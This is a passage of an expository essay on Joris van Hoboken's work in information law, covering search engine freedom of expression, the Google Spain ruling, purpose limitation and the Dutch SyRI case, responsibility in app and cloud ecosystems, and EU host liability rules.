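# Joris van Hoboken on platform regulation and the EU law of AI

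## Van Hoboken's career and his theory of free expression for search engines

Joris van Hoboken (born 1978) is professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam. He writes about intermediaries, the services that carry, store or help people find information that others supply. Starting with search engines, he has studied who is responsible for what these services do and how far the state may direct them.

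Van Hoboken has degrees in theoretical mathematics (2002) and law (2006), according to *Prof. J.V.J. van Hoboken*, his profile at IViR, his Amsterdam institute. In 2006 he co-directed Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and he sat on its board from 2007 to 2017, so he was an advocate in the debates he studied. He took his doctorate in 2012 and worked at New York University from 2013 to 2016. Later he held a part-time chair at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). According to VUB's *Joris Van Hoboken*, the chair had the support of Microsoft, which owns a search engine.

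That chair ended in September 2022, and it is unclear whether he kept another post in Brussels. IViR lists him as a professor at VUB's Brussels School of Governance, but his CPDP conference biography, *Joris van Joboken* (the organisers' misspelling), describes his time at VUB as past. Neither page is dated.

His later work often deals with three EU laws, none of which was in force when he finished his thesis. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs the processing of personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 keeps the older rules that shield intermediaries from liability for users' content and adds duties for online services. The AI Act of 2024 sets duties for AI systems and general-purpose models according to risk.

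### Why ranking is a judgement

The thesis became a book, *Search engine freedom* (2012), on how to classify search engines under the law of free expression. Lawyers knew roughly how freedom of expression applied to newspapers and internet access providers, but a search engine resembles both in some respects and neither in others. Van Hoboken worked out its position by comparing it with the press, internet access providers and public libraries.

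The law protects a newspaper because its editors decide what deserves the front page, and a government that decided for them would be a censor. An access provider is valuable to its customers because it lets everything through, and a provider that filters, on its own initiative or on a ministry's orders, interferes with other people's speech. Libraries are the least obvious comparison for search engines and perhaps the most useful. A librarian chooses books, as an editor chooses articles, but does so for the reader's purposes and under a professional ethic of broad access. The US Supreme Court considered this mix of selection and access in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), where a plurality upheld internet filters in subsidised libraries partly because librarians have always had to judge which material is worth having.

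People expect search engines to make the whole web findable, which is the access provider's ideal, and also to put good pages first, which is closer to the editor's. Van Hoboken treats this as a real conflict between universal access and information quality, and engineering can't remove it. An index that included every page and favoured none would be useless, because readers look at only the first few of ten million results, but any ranking that improves quality for readers moves some pages down.

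His example is the query [uva], which can refer to the University of Amsterdam or the University of Virginia, and means "grape" in Spanish and Italian. Nothing in the web pages themselves determines which should rank first. A search engine can use the browser's language, the user's location, links between sites and earlier users' clicks, but someone has to decide which of these signals to count and how much weight to give each. Even if the engine interprets the query as the University of Amsterdam, it must still choose between the university's home page, the student newspaper and a report of a campus scandal. A result can be correct only relative to some idea of what the user wanted or ought to see.

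Using a formula to make these choices doesn't seem to remove opinion from them, because engineers write the formula, test it against human ratings of relevance, and change it when they dislike the results. They exercise their judgement earlier than a newspaper editor does, and it covers millions of queries at once.

### From judgement to legal protection

From there the argument goes as follows:

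1. Ranking search results is an editorial choice.
2. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the freedom to receive and impart information, covers that choice.
3. The reason for the protection, and the measure of its strength, is what search does for the people who look for information and the people who publish it.
4. Article 10 allows proportionate limits, so protection does not put ranking beyond the law.

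Older case law supports applying Article 10 to a search engine's editorial choices. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to receive Soviet television by satellite dish. The European Court of Human Rights held that companies can rely on Article 10 and that it covers the means of transmission and reception as well as the content. The same reasoning seems to extend to an index of the web.

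Under Article 10 of the Convention, a state may restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves one of the listed aims, such as protecting the rights of others, and is necessary in a democratic society. Courts take "necessary" to mean that the restriction must be proportionate to its aim.

The theory's most original claim is that protection rests on the service to users and publishers, and an American case shows how much depends on this claim. SearchKing, an Oklahoma company, sold advertising space on other people's websites at prices linked to PageRank, the score Google gave each site for its importance. In 2002 Google cut SearchKing's own score, and the company sued for interference with its business. A federal court dismissed the case in 2003. SearchKing had argued that PageRank could not be an opinion because a mathematical process produced it. The judge accepted that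 the process was objective but found that the resulting score was an opinion about a site's significance, much like a credit agency's rating of a bond. She held that the First Amendment fully protected such opinions, so Google was not liable even if it had meant to hurt SearchKing.

Van Hoboken agrees with the *SearchKing* court that a ranking expresses a judgement. The University of Amsterdam's list of his work includes a newspaper piece from the year of his thesis titled "Google heeft een mening" ("Google has an opinion"). But the court protected Google's ranking because it was speech, and did not have to ask whether the demotion helped people searching the web. For van Hoboken, that is the main question. A demotion that keeps link-sellers from gaming the results deserves strong protection because it serves users. One made out of spite would still count as expression, but a legislature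 could justify forbidding it much more easily, since it serves only the company.

The objection to this view is that a ranking is an editorial choice only in a weak sense. Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale argued in *Federal Search Commission?* (2008) that rankings contain expression but mostly channel people to websites. Nobody reads a results page to learn what Google thinks, as they would an editorial. They concluded that the First Amendment should leave ample room to regulate search. Their description is right, and it seriously weakens the *SearchKing* line of reasoning. It weakens van Hoboken's argument less, because he never needed the results page to be an editorial. If search is valuable for its function, calling it functional is no objection. James Grimmelmann reached a position similar to van Hoboken's in the American debate. His *Speech Engines* (2014) described the search engine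 as an adviser to its users, free to give its honest view of relevance and answerable if it deceives them.

American law has mostly continued to focus on the speaker's rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated the curation of social media feeds as expressive activity, but it expressly did not decide whether this applies to algorithms that respond only to how users behave.

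### Three parties with different claims

Van Hoboken separates the claims of search engines, users and information providers, because the phrase "search engine freedom" can suggest that whatever is good for the search engine's freedom is good for freedom of expression. Search engines want to rank results as they see fit. Users want to find information, and Article 10 protects receiving information as well as imparting it. Information providers, his term for everyone who puts material on the web, want an audience.

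These claims constantly conflict. A provider cannot have a general right to a high ranking, because the top of the page has room for only a few and every provider would have the same right. The provider is in a better position against the state. When a government has a page removed from the results, it restricts the page's author and potential readers as well as the search company. The company may care least of the three, because it handles billions of pages and has little reason to go to court over one. This is also why the rules on its liability matter so much to everyone else.

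To sort the claims, van Hoboken uses a diagram with four parts. One side distinguishes the relation between the state and a private party from the relation between two private parties. The other distinguishes negative duties, to refrain from interfering, from positive duties, to do something. With an example for each part, it comes out like this:

| | Negative duty | Positive duty |
|---|---|---|
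| **State and private party** | A ministry may not order a search engine to hide a site that criticises it | Parliament makes search engines label advertising, to protect users |
| **Private parties** | A search engine does not bury a publisher's site out of spite | A search engine tells a publisher why a site disappeared |

The parts have very different legal weight. Article 10 binds states, so the ban on state interference is enforceable law. Duties between private parties exist only so far as the state creates them, and the European Court rarely forces it to. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), campaigners wanted to collect signatures in a privately owned shopping centre that had in effect become their town centre. They lost because they could still reach people elsewhere. The court did not rule out requiring the state to act where a private owner's refusal would make any effective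 exercise of the freedom impossible.

A site that vanishes from Google is in a similar position to the campaigners, and whether it can reach people "elsewhere" depends on the facts. The European Commission found in 2017 that Google had more than 90% of the search market in most countries of the European Economic Area. Although Google is not a state, a share that large makes the lower half of the diagram relevant in practice.

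### Diversity, and the case against a search regulator

In 2012, Van Hoboken argued against state action to promote diversity in search results. Such action would be the obvious way for a state to fulfil a positive duty, and European states have long promoted diversity in broadcasting. But he found too little evidence that search engines harmed diversity, and he opposed a general regime of sector-specific regulation for search.

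The evidence at the time pointed both ways. In *Googlearchy* (2003), Matthew Hindman and colleagues showed that links to political websites were concentrated on a handful of sites. Since search engines used links to rank pages, they could be expected to make popular sites even more popular. Santo Fortunato and colleagues tested this prediction against traffic data in a 2006 paper in *PNAS*. They found that search sent less traffic to the most popular sites than surfing from link to link would have, because people search for specific things. Later work has not made the case for intervention much stronger. Ronald Robertson and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that Google users in the United States chose to engage with more partisan news than Google's results had shown them.

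The theory also supports caution on principle, because a regulator that enforced diverse results would need its own view of what a good answer to a query is, and would therefore be ranking results indirectly. In broadcasting, states could point to scarce frequencies as an excuse for some involvement of this kind, but search has no such scarcity.

On competition, however, evidence of harm did emerge. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for giving its own price-comparison service a prominent place while demoting competitors. Even the highest-ranked competitor appeared on average only on the fourth page of results. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024. The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on the largest "gatekeeper" companies, now forbids them to favour their own services in rankings and requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions. This is a fairly broad rule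 about the content of rankings, so it goes further than van Hoboken had recommended. It does not refute him, because the Commission's case concerned harm to rival price-comparison services and to consumers, and did not depend on showing that citizens were seeing too narrow a range of opinion. His theory also gives a company only a weak claim to protection when it promotes its own service against its own standard of relevance.

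### Transparency and the DSA

Van Hoboken saw both benefits and risks in search engine transparency. Users who know how an engine ranks results can judge how far to trust it, and publishers can find out why they lost readers. Disclosure also makes it possible to keep paid placement separate from other results. Press law has long required this separation, and he examines in the book how the rule applies to search. But a full account of the ranking signals would help spammers manipulate the results, and an authority could use a duty to explain editorial choices to put pressure on the editor.

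EU legislators later tried to make search rankings more transparent without making them easier to manipulate. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 required search engines to publish the main parameters of their ranking and the relative importance of each. It did not require them to disclose algorithms, or anything else that would with reasonable certainty let people manipulate the results to consumers' harm.

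The DSA has a similar rule for recommender systems, the software that suggests or prioritises content for users. Under Article 27, an online platform must set out the main parameters it uses in plain language in its terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If the platform offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch between them directly from the place where the content appears. Article 27 applies only to "online platforms", which under the DSA do not include search engines as such. Article 38 covers search engines, but only very large ones, along with very large platforms. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about a person.

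These rules are close to what van Hoboken's theory would permit, whether or not EU legislators had it in mind. Neither article requires a service to rank any particular result first. With profiling off, a search engine that receives the query [uva] may not use the person's search history to guess whether they mean the university or the grape. The engine still has to choose which meaning to favor, and Article 38 leaves that choice to it.

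A paragraph in the terms and conditions may not help anyone. *Democratizing algorithmic news recommenders*, which van Hoboken wrote with Jaron Harambam and Natali Helberger in 2018, focuses on giving readers more influence over news algorithms instead of making the algorithms more transparent. It proposes letting readers switch between recommender "personae", which are ready-made settings with different characters. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act guarantees a very modest version of that choice, and companies can make it tiresome to use. In October 2025, in a case brought by van Hoboken's former organisation Bits of Freedom, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta at first instance to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling, which Facebook and Instagram had been resetting.

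### Google Spain and the missing freedom

The hardest test of Van Hoboken's theory came from data protection law, two years after his thesis. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, objected that a Google search for his name led to two 1998 notices in the newspaper *La Vanguardia* about the forced sale of his property over social security debts. The notices were accurate, and the newspaper had been legally required to print them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice ruled that he could nonetheless ask Google to remove the links from the results for his name.

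The Court reached this result by finding that a search engine does something of its own, which is much like van Hoboken's starting point. Google had argued, in effect, that it merely passed on what others published, but the judges reasoned that a search on a name puts together a profile of a person that no single publisher made. They therefore held that the search engine is a controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data and so bears most of the duties.

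Having found that the engine acts for itself, though, the Court gave it no freedom of expression to go with the responsibility. It described Google's interest as economic. As a rule, it held, the rights of the person override both that interest and the public's interest in finding the page, unless something such as a role in public life tips the balance. The publisher's freedom did not enter into the weighing at all. Yet the Court's own Advocate General, Niilo Jääskinen, had advised the year before that the operator of a search engine exercises freedom of expression. Stefan Kulk and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius put the complaint in the title of their 2014 article: *Did the Court Forget About Freedom of Expression?*

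Van Hoboken wrote a case note on the judgment for the journal *European Human Rights Cases*, and the University of Amsterdam also lists an article of his from that year for information professionals, "Google Edit voor People Search?". The word "edit" fits because, after the ruling, Google had to decide, request by request, which facts about a person the public should be able to find under that person's name. Google did this editorial work under a legal presumption in favour of removal. Under his 2012 theory, the result for Costeja González could still be right, as a proportionate limit that protects the rights of others, but the reasoning was wrong because the court never weighed the claims of users, publishers and the search engine as claims of free expression.

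Courts have since corrected part of this. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice named the freedom of information of internet users as a right to be weighed. Two months later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a businesswoman's request that Google remove a link to a television report on how employers get rid of staff. It held that the broadcaster's freedom of expression had to be taken into account, and the link stayed. The court accepted that Google's results can influence opinion considerably, but held that Google could rely only on its freedom to do business because its service does not aim to spread particular opinions. Courts had now recognised two of the three claims that van Hoboken had distinguished, but not the search engine's own claim to freedom of expression.

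The European Court of Human Rights has been more generous to intermediaries. In *Google LLC and Others v. Russia* (2025), it held that Russia had breached Article 10 by penalising Google over YouTube videos and for refusing to restore a suspended channel. But the case concerned hosting and a government set on silencing its critics, so it does not settle how the Court would treat an ordinary rule about search ranking.

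This difference matters in *GC and Others*, which concerned, among other things, links to old reports of criminal proceedings. The Court held that even where a search engine may keep such a link, once the person has asked for removal it must arrange the results so that pages on the current legal position come first. Van Hoboken's theory could probably accept this rule, since it spares the person a false impression and gives users better information. But the theory would require the judges to recognise that deciding the order of results interferes with an editorial choice, and to explain why the interference was necessary. The Court did not address this in its judgment.

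## Data protection: limits on collection, limits on use, and how software is made

In *Google Spain*, the Court of Justice held Google responsible for what it did with facts that a newspaper had lawfully printed. Several American companies and advisers wanted most of privacy law to work this way, so that organisations could collect personal data freely and the law would apply only when they used it harmfully. Van Hoboken discussed this idea in *From Collection to Use in Privacy Regulation?* (2016), a chapter that compares European and American law. It appeared in *Exploring the Boundaries of Big Data*, which van der Sloot, Broeders and Schrijvers (2016) edited for the WRR, a council that advises the Dutch government on long-term policy.

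The case for dropping limits on collection has four premises:

1. Phones, websites and sensors gather data all the time, so nobody can sensibly decide about each act of gathering.
2. People don't read privacy notices and often can't refuse, so their consent protects them poorly.
3. Nobody knows in advance what data will be good for, so fixing the purpose at the start prevents useful discoveries.
4. The harm comes from what organisations do with data, so the law should act there.

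In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) named the backers of the campaign to remove limits on collection as Craig Mundie of Microsoft, the World Economic Forum and PCAST, the council of scientists that advised President Obama. He called the campaign lobbying by US business. He guessed that companies feared limits on collection more than limits on use, because they could gradually loosen the rules on use once they held the data.

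That may be right about the motive, but the second premise is true no matter who argues it. Landau (2015), writing in *Science*, cited an estimate that an average person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies of every website they visit. She also quoted the law professor Fred Cate's remark that a company can always get a high rate of consent by making it a condition of opening an account.

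### What the two legal systems limit

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted privacy guidelines in 1980 that list collection limitation and use limitation as separate principles. Digital Policy Portal's *New Approaches to Information Privacy* (2016) traces most data protection laws back to the guidelines' eight principles.

Two principles of the GDPR conflict with the proposal. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process them later in a way incompatible with those purposes. A clinic needs its patients' test results, but it would break this principle by selling them to an insurer. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes. A torch app does not need the phone's address book, so copying it breaks this principle even if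 nobody opens the copy.

Collecting personal data counts as processing under the GDPR, so a controller needs a legal ground to collect it, such as consent or a contract. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires that personal data be processed for "specified purposes". EU legislators therefore couldn't abolish purpose limitation just by amending the GDPR.

The United States has no general law of this kind. A company may usually collect what it likes unless a statute for its sector forbids it, and some of those statutes already regulate use. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, credit bureaus may compile files on nearly every adult but may release a report only for listed purposes such as lending or insurance.

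Under the proposal, good rules on use would add protection in the United States, where there is little, but in the EU they would mostly replace protection that people already have. American courts might also strike such rules down. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that stopped drug companies from using records of doctors' prescriptions for marketing, because the law restricted speech. Some American legislators have since chosen to limit collection instead. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, in effect since October 2025, limits it to what a company reasonably needs for the product the customer asked for.

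### How well the premises hold up

Organisations do gather data everywhere, but partly because the law lets them. The torch app doesn't need to copy address books to work as a torch. If regulators enforced data minimisation, organisations would gather less, so the first premise can't by itself justify giving up the principle.

The third premise overstates how rigid the GDPR is. A controller may reuse data for a new purpose if that purpose is compatible with the old one. Compatibility depends on factors such as the link between the two purposes, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the person. Reuse for research or statistics normally counts as compatible if there are safeguards. Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016), in *Regime Change?*, judged that the regulation tightened the rules on collection but had mixed results on purpose limitation and on how long controllers may keep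 data.

The fourth premise looks the weakest. In *Why Collection Matters*, Brookman and Hans (2013) argued that consumers have a legitimate interest in whether their data is collected, whatever happens to it next. A thief can steal a database that its owner never misused, and a court can order the owner to hand it over. The European Court of Human Rights took a similar view of data held by the state in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* (2008). It held that merely storing data about someone's private life interferes with that person's rights, and it ruled against the United Kingdom because the police had kept the DNA of two people who had not been convicted.

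Defenders of use-based rules rightly reply that limits on collection do little to protect people in practice as long as a click on "Yes" satisfies them. O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices, will our privacy regulations be good enough?* describes their alternative. Before using data, a business would assess the likelihood of harm, the public benefit and people's expectations, and the burden would pass from the person who now has to read the policy to the organisation that profits. This is a strong case for having rules on use, but a much weaker one for having no other rules. In Brookings' *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr wanted surveillance law to keep regulating how the state collects evidence and to start regulating use and disclosure too.

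The WRR, the council that had published van Hoboken's chapter, went further than he did towards regulating use. According to its *Big data privacy and security*, the council's policy brief of January 2017 called for a "crucial shift" from regulating collection to regulating analysis and use, with extra safeguards for citizens. The brief dealt with national security, policing and the fight against fraud, and a Dutch court soon had to rule on an anti-fraud system.

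### SyRI

Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, is a good test of the proposal because it used only files that the state already had. Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, list municipalities, the tax administration, the immigration service and the employee insurance agency among the bodies that contributed data. The law allowed these bodies to combine 17 broad types of data, including health, education, finances, employment and "integration".

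A SyRI project began when several agencies proposed a neighbourhood to the minister, who decided after hearing a steering group made up of the same agencies. The system then linked the agencies' files under pseudonyms and compared them with a model of what fraud looked like. The ministry checked the people the model flagged and sent risk reports back to the agencies, which could investigate. Residents did not learn that they had been in the system unless an investigation followed. The agencies used SyRI only in what they called "problem" neighbourhoods. In 2019, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud.

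A coalition of civil society groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had kept the risk model, its indicators and its thresholds secret even from the court. The judges therefore could not check the state's assurance that the model was a simple decision tree, or rule out that it linked people to fraud because they were poor or had an immigrant background.

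The court also found that the law did not adequately address purpose limitation and data minimisation. The judges found it hard to think of any personal data that SyRI could not process. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the files it linked. The steering group's advice did not bind the minister, and its members had an interest in catching fraud.

A limit on collection alone would not have stopped SyRI, since each agency presumably had a lawful reason to keep its own files. A ban on harmful uses might not have stopped it either, because catching fraud is a legitimate aim, and the GDPR's preamble lists fraud monitoring as something for which national law may permit profiling. The court instead asked whether the state needed to join these files for this purpose. Purpose limitation allows a court to ask that, because it ties later use to the reason for collecting.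 A defender of use-based rules could still cite the judgment as support, since the judges examined a use. But defenders of such rules want the organisation that uses the data to assess the risks, and SyRI's steering group did roughly that.

Appelman and colleagues thought the court's focus on safeguards was "entirely justified", but criticized it for reading GDPR principles into the Convention, which belongs to a separate legal order, without properly explaining why. They also objected that the court had declined to decide whether SyRI broke any specific article of the GDPR, or whether the legislation was clear enough to count as a legal basis.

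They worried mainly that transparency would not be enough. If the state published its indicators, a court could check them for bias, but someone would still have to decide whether the state should treat the residents of a poor district as suspects at all. They also doubted that data protection law was the right tool for protecting people from such systems, and wanted more scrutiny of the policy choices behind them. These doubts qualified van Hoboken's view in 2021 that purpose limitation works and should stay.

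Finally, the article criticised a bill that opponents called "Super SyRI", which set out a general framework for data sharing between agencies and left many details to government decrees. The authors argued that this fitted badly with the "special responsibility" the court had placed on a state that adopts new technology. Parliament passed an amended version of the bill in 2024.

The judgment's effect is debatable. The Digital Freedom Fund, which funded the case, reports in *The SyRI Victory* that the employment agency began to review its own fraud systems and that many municipal councils questioned theirs. The tax service shut one down, though the data protection authority was also investigating it. In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment*, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Van Bekkum (2021) cautioned that the ruling is limited to the circumstances of the case, so little can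 be concluded from it about fraud detection in general. According to *Addressing discrimination in algorithmic profiling*, a later study of two Dutch social security agencies, the GDPR and the AI Act require agencies to reduce the risk of discrimination but offer limited guidance on how.

### How software is made now

Unlike SyRI, where a minister decided and a court could have inspected the model, much commercial software has neither a single decision-maker nor a stable design. In *Privacy after the Agile Turn* (2018), the computer scientist Seda Gürses and van Hoboken argued that three changes in the software industry had made the mental models behind privacy regulation out of date. Gürses listed these changes in a 2016 talk, *Privacy Research Paradigms, Privacy Engineering and the Agile Turn*, as the moves from shrink-wrapped software to services, from PCs to the cloud, and from waterfall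 to agile development.

The first change was the move from boxed software to online services. In 1995 a customer bought a word processor in a box, and its maker learned nothing about the letters she wrote. An online word processor stores her letters on a company's servers and can record every click. Privacy law tends to treat collection as an event, at which the company gives notice and the customer agrees. That suits a registration card in a software box much better than a service that collects data as long as she types.

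The company that runs the online word processor probably rents its servers from a cloud provider. The GDPR distinguishes the controller from the processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. A start-up with four employees that rents servers from Amazon is formally the one giving instructions, but in practice it clicks through Amazon's standard terms and chooses from the services Amazon has designed.

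The way software is developed also changed. Under the waterfall method, a team wrote a full specification, built the product, tested it and released it, perhaps once a year. An agile team releases small changes every few weeks, or many times a day, and tests them on some of its users to decide what to build next. Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to assess the impact of high-risk processing before it begins, but an agile team may have replaced the design by the time the assessment is finished. Purpose limitation is also harder to apply, because a team that learns what to build by observing its users can hardly specify at the outset why it is observing them, except in vague terms such as "to improve our services".

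The text of the GDPR is less static than this criticism suggests. Controllers must review their assessment when the risk changes, and Article 25 requires them to build in data protection both when they choose their methods and during the processing. Fast releases also have advantages for privacy, because a company that discovers a leak can fix it for everyone the same afternoon, whereas faults in boxed software remained until customers installed a newer version. The thesis seems right about how companies and lawyers work, but somewhat too critical of the GDPR.

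### Who answers for a running app

Gürses and van Hoboken also argued that modular production makes it hard to allocate responsibility. They knew the problem from mobile apps. According to the University of Amsterdam, they and four others wrote a 2017 study for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, on how apps are developed and how developers can implement the GDPR.

Suppose a three-person firm in Utrecht makes an app for runners. They write the training plans themselves but rely on other companies for cloud storage, an analytics kit that reports taps and crashes, and an advertising network's kit. Outside code like these kits generally runs with the app's permissions, so if a runner gives the app access to her location, the advertising kit can usually access it too.

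The controller can differ for each flow, depending on who makes the decisions:

| Data flow | Who decides | Probable controller |
|---|---|---|
| Routes and heart rates, to show runners their progress | The firm | The firm |
| The same records on rented servers | The firm, within what the cloud provider offers | The firm, with the provider as processor |
| Taps and crashes, which the analytics company also uses for its own products | Both | Both for collecting and sending; the analytics company alone for its own later use |
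| Location and an advertising identifier, sent to the network | The firm embeds the kit to earn money; the network designs what it collects | Both for collecting and sending; the network alone for its later profiling |

The last two rows follow two judgments of the Court of Justice. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), the Court held that a German education company with a Facebook page was a joint controller, with Facebook, of data about the page's visitors, although the company saw only anonymous statistics. In *Fashion ID* (2019), an online clothes shop had embedded Facebook's "Like" button. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

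In *Responsibility for Data Protection in a Networked World* (2019), Mahieu, van Hoboken and Asghari examined the Court's approach, which rests on a principle of "effective and complete protection" for the people whose data are at stake. They found that it is often unclear who is a controller in a network of services, and that even when several parties clearly are, the law does too little to settle how much each must do.

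They apply this to the right of access, which is hard to exercise in the running app example. A runner asks the firm in Utrecht for her data. The firm can send the routes and heart rates, and it must tell her who received the rest. The network holds her advertising profile, so she writes to the network as well. It may know her only as an identifier on a phone and may reply that it can't tell which records are hers. She may then be unable to see the profile, even though both companies are controllers.

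Other lawyers have had similar trouble with these concepts. Brendan Van Alsenoy's thesis, *Regulating data protection*, found that technological and social change had made "controller" and "processor" increasingly difficult to apply. *Data subjects as data controllers* criticises the Court for adding to the confusion by defining "controller" so broadly that people might become controllers of data about themselves.

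There is still a case for the broad definition. The firm can't inspect the network's servers, but it can decide not to embed the kit, and liability gives it a reason to consider that decision carefully. It is less clear that firms do. Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared nearly two million Android apps from before and after the GDPR took effect, and reported in 2021 that third-party tracking had changed little.

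### Privacy engineers and cloud providers

Researchers in privacy engineering, the craft of building legal protections into software, have taken up the thesis about agile development. Blagovesta Kostova, Gürses and Carmela Troncoso reviewed the field's literature in 2020 and found that its proposed solutions tended to assume one designer in control of a whole system. Systems made of many constantly changing services don't have such a designer. This supports the 2018 chapter, but hardly independently, since Gürses worked on both.

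Rommetveit and van Dijk's *Privacy engineering and the techno-regulatory imaginary* (2022) is a sociological study of the profession. They describe how privacy engineering developed to carry out the GDPR's duties on design, and they treat it as part of a broader vision in which technology itself is supposed to protect fundamental rights. On their account, the law has been changing how engineers work, even as it lags behind their practice. This qualifies the criticism that the regulation rests on outdated ideas about software, though an engineer at the Utrecht firm could still do little about code written elsewhere.

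The companies that supply the components can do much more. In 2021 Apple began to require iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. This changed the data flows of many small firms faster than any regulator could, and on Apple's own terms. The French competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 for the way it had applied the rule.

*The Many Shades of Clouds* (2026), by Petros Terzis, A. Mittal and van Hoboken, is about this sort of power among cloud providers. The authors argue that lawyers have regulated the products and services that come out of the cloud but never treated cloud infrastructure as a single object, and have therefore missed two abilities of its operators. One is to make things "calculable and legible" for administration, which presumably includes metering and pricing whatever customers do. The other is to set the pace of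 innovation worldwide by steering the direction of technology. The authors blame lawyers' habit of looking for the next gap in the rules, as if law and technology moved along one line and the law had only to catch up.

This goes further than the 2018 chapter, where the cloud was mainly a reason why responsibility was hard to assign. In the table above, the cloud provider is a processor, the party that takes instructions. That label may be correct for the runner's heart rate, but it would be misleading about who depends on whom. The article is critical of these providers, though one of them, Microsoft, supported van Hoboken's Brussels chair.

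EU competition policy has begun to treat the cloud operators as powerful in their own right. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than three-quarters of the world market for public cloud computing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can Europe's Digital Markets Act and Data Act Rein In Cloud Hyperscalers?* On 25 June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, reported a draft decision in October. In early December, Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, still described the designation as forthcoming.

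The think tank ICLE (2026) objects that the Commission relies on an expansive reading of the Act's qualitative criteria because it lacks the user numbers. This may succeed as a legal objection, but it also illustrates the complaint made by Terzis, Mittal and van Hoboken. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper when it has enough users, but hardly anyone who opens the running app knows that she is using Amazon's cloud.

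If the Commission confirms the designations, the two companies will have six months to comply. From 12 January 2027, the Data Act, another EU law, will ban charges for switching cloud providers. The firm in Utrecht could then leave Amazon more cheaply, but in the current market it would probably move to Microsoft or Google.

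## Liability for users' content and the enforcement of the Digital Services Act

EU data protection law imposes duties on almost everyone who helps decide what happens to personal data, even a clothes shop whose website has a "Like" button. For other unlawful material that users put online, such as defamation or offers of counterfeit goods, the EU has instead limited companies' liability since 2000, when the E-Commerce Directive created safe harbours for internet access, caching (making temporary copies to speed up delivery) and hosting. A company that meets the conditions of a safe harbour is not liable for what its users supply.

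Article 14 of the directive exempts a host from liability if it does not know of the illegal content and, when someone claims damages, is also unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it to keep the exemption. Courts can still order a host to end an infringement, but Article 15 forbids states from requiring hosts to monitor everything their users store.

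Suppose a customer of a web-hosting company publishes a page that calls a local dentist a fraud. The dentist can sue the customer at once. The hosting company is not liable until it learns of the page, usually because the dentist complains. It then has to decide whether the accusation is true, with no good way of finding out. Most companies would remove the page, because they may owe the dentist damages if they keep a false page up, while the directive gives the customer no remedy if they take a true one down.

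### The "passive" host

Under the text of Article 14, a host's protection depends on what it knew and what it did next. The Court of Justice added another condition in *Google France* (2010). Louis Vuitton had complained that sellers of imitations could buy its name as a keyword for advertisements beside Google's search results. The Court held that Article 14 could protect Google as the host of those advertisements, but only if its role was neutral, meaning that its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive". Taking payment and matching keywords to searches did not disqualify Google, though helping advertisers write their texts might.

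The phrase came from the directive's preamble. Within the year, Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen pointed out that the passage was about access and caching, and doubted that it applied to hosts. The Court still kept the test in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011). It held that a marketplace plays an "active role", and loses the safe harbour for the offers concerned, when it helps sellers by optimising how their offers are presented or by promoting them.

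If a seller lists counterfeit perfume on his own website, the company that rents him the server is almost entirely passive, and Article 14 protects it until someone complains. If he puts the same listing on eBay and eBay advertises it, eBay may lose that protection, even though nobody there knows any more about the perfume than the server company does.

In van Hoboken's view, a test of this kind misdescribes any service that selects and ranks. Such a service is never passive, because its purpose is to order other people's material, and this involves editorial judgement. But it can judge that a page is relevant to a query without knowing whether the page is lawful. The test treats control over the order of results as a sign of knowledge about their content, though the two have little connection for a service that handles billions of pages. It also puts search companies in an awkward position,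 since Google won *SearchKing* because the court saw its ranking as an opinion, while in *Google France* its protection depended on having as little to do with the content as possible.

Under the test, a forum that deleted most insults but missed a few could also be at greater risk of liability than one that let them all stand. Dutch courts held that forums which moderate or check users' posts lose the exemption because they have actively engaged with the content, according to the Dutch chapter of *Internal Market and Digital Economy*, a report for FIDE, a federation of European law associations.

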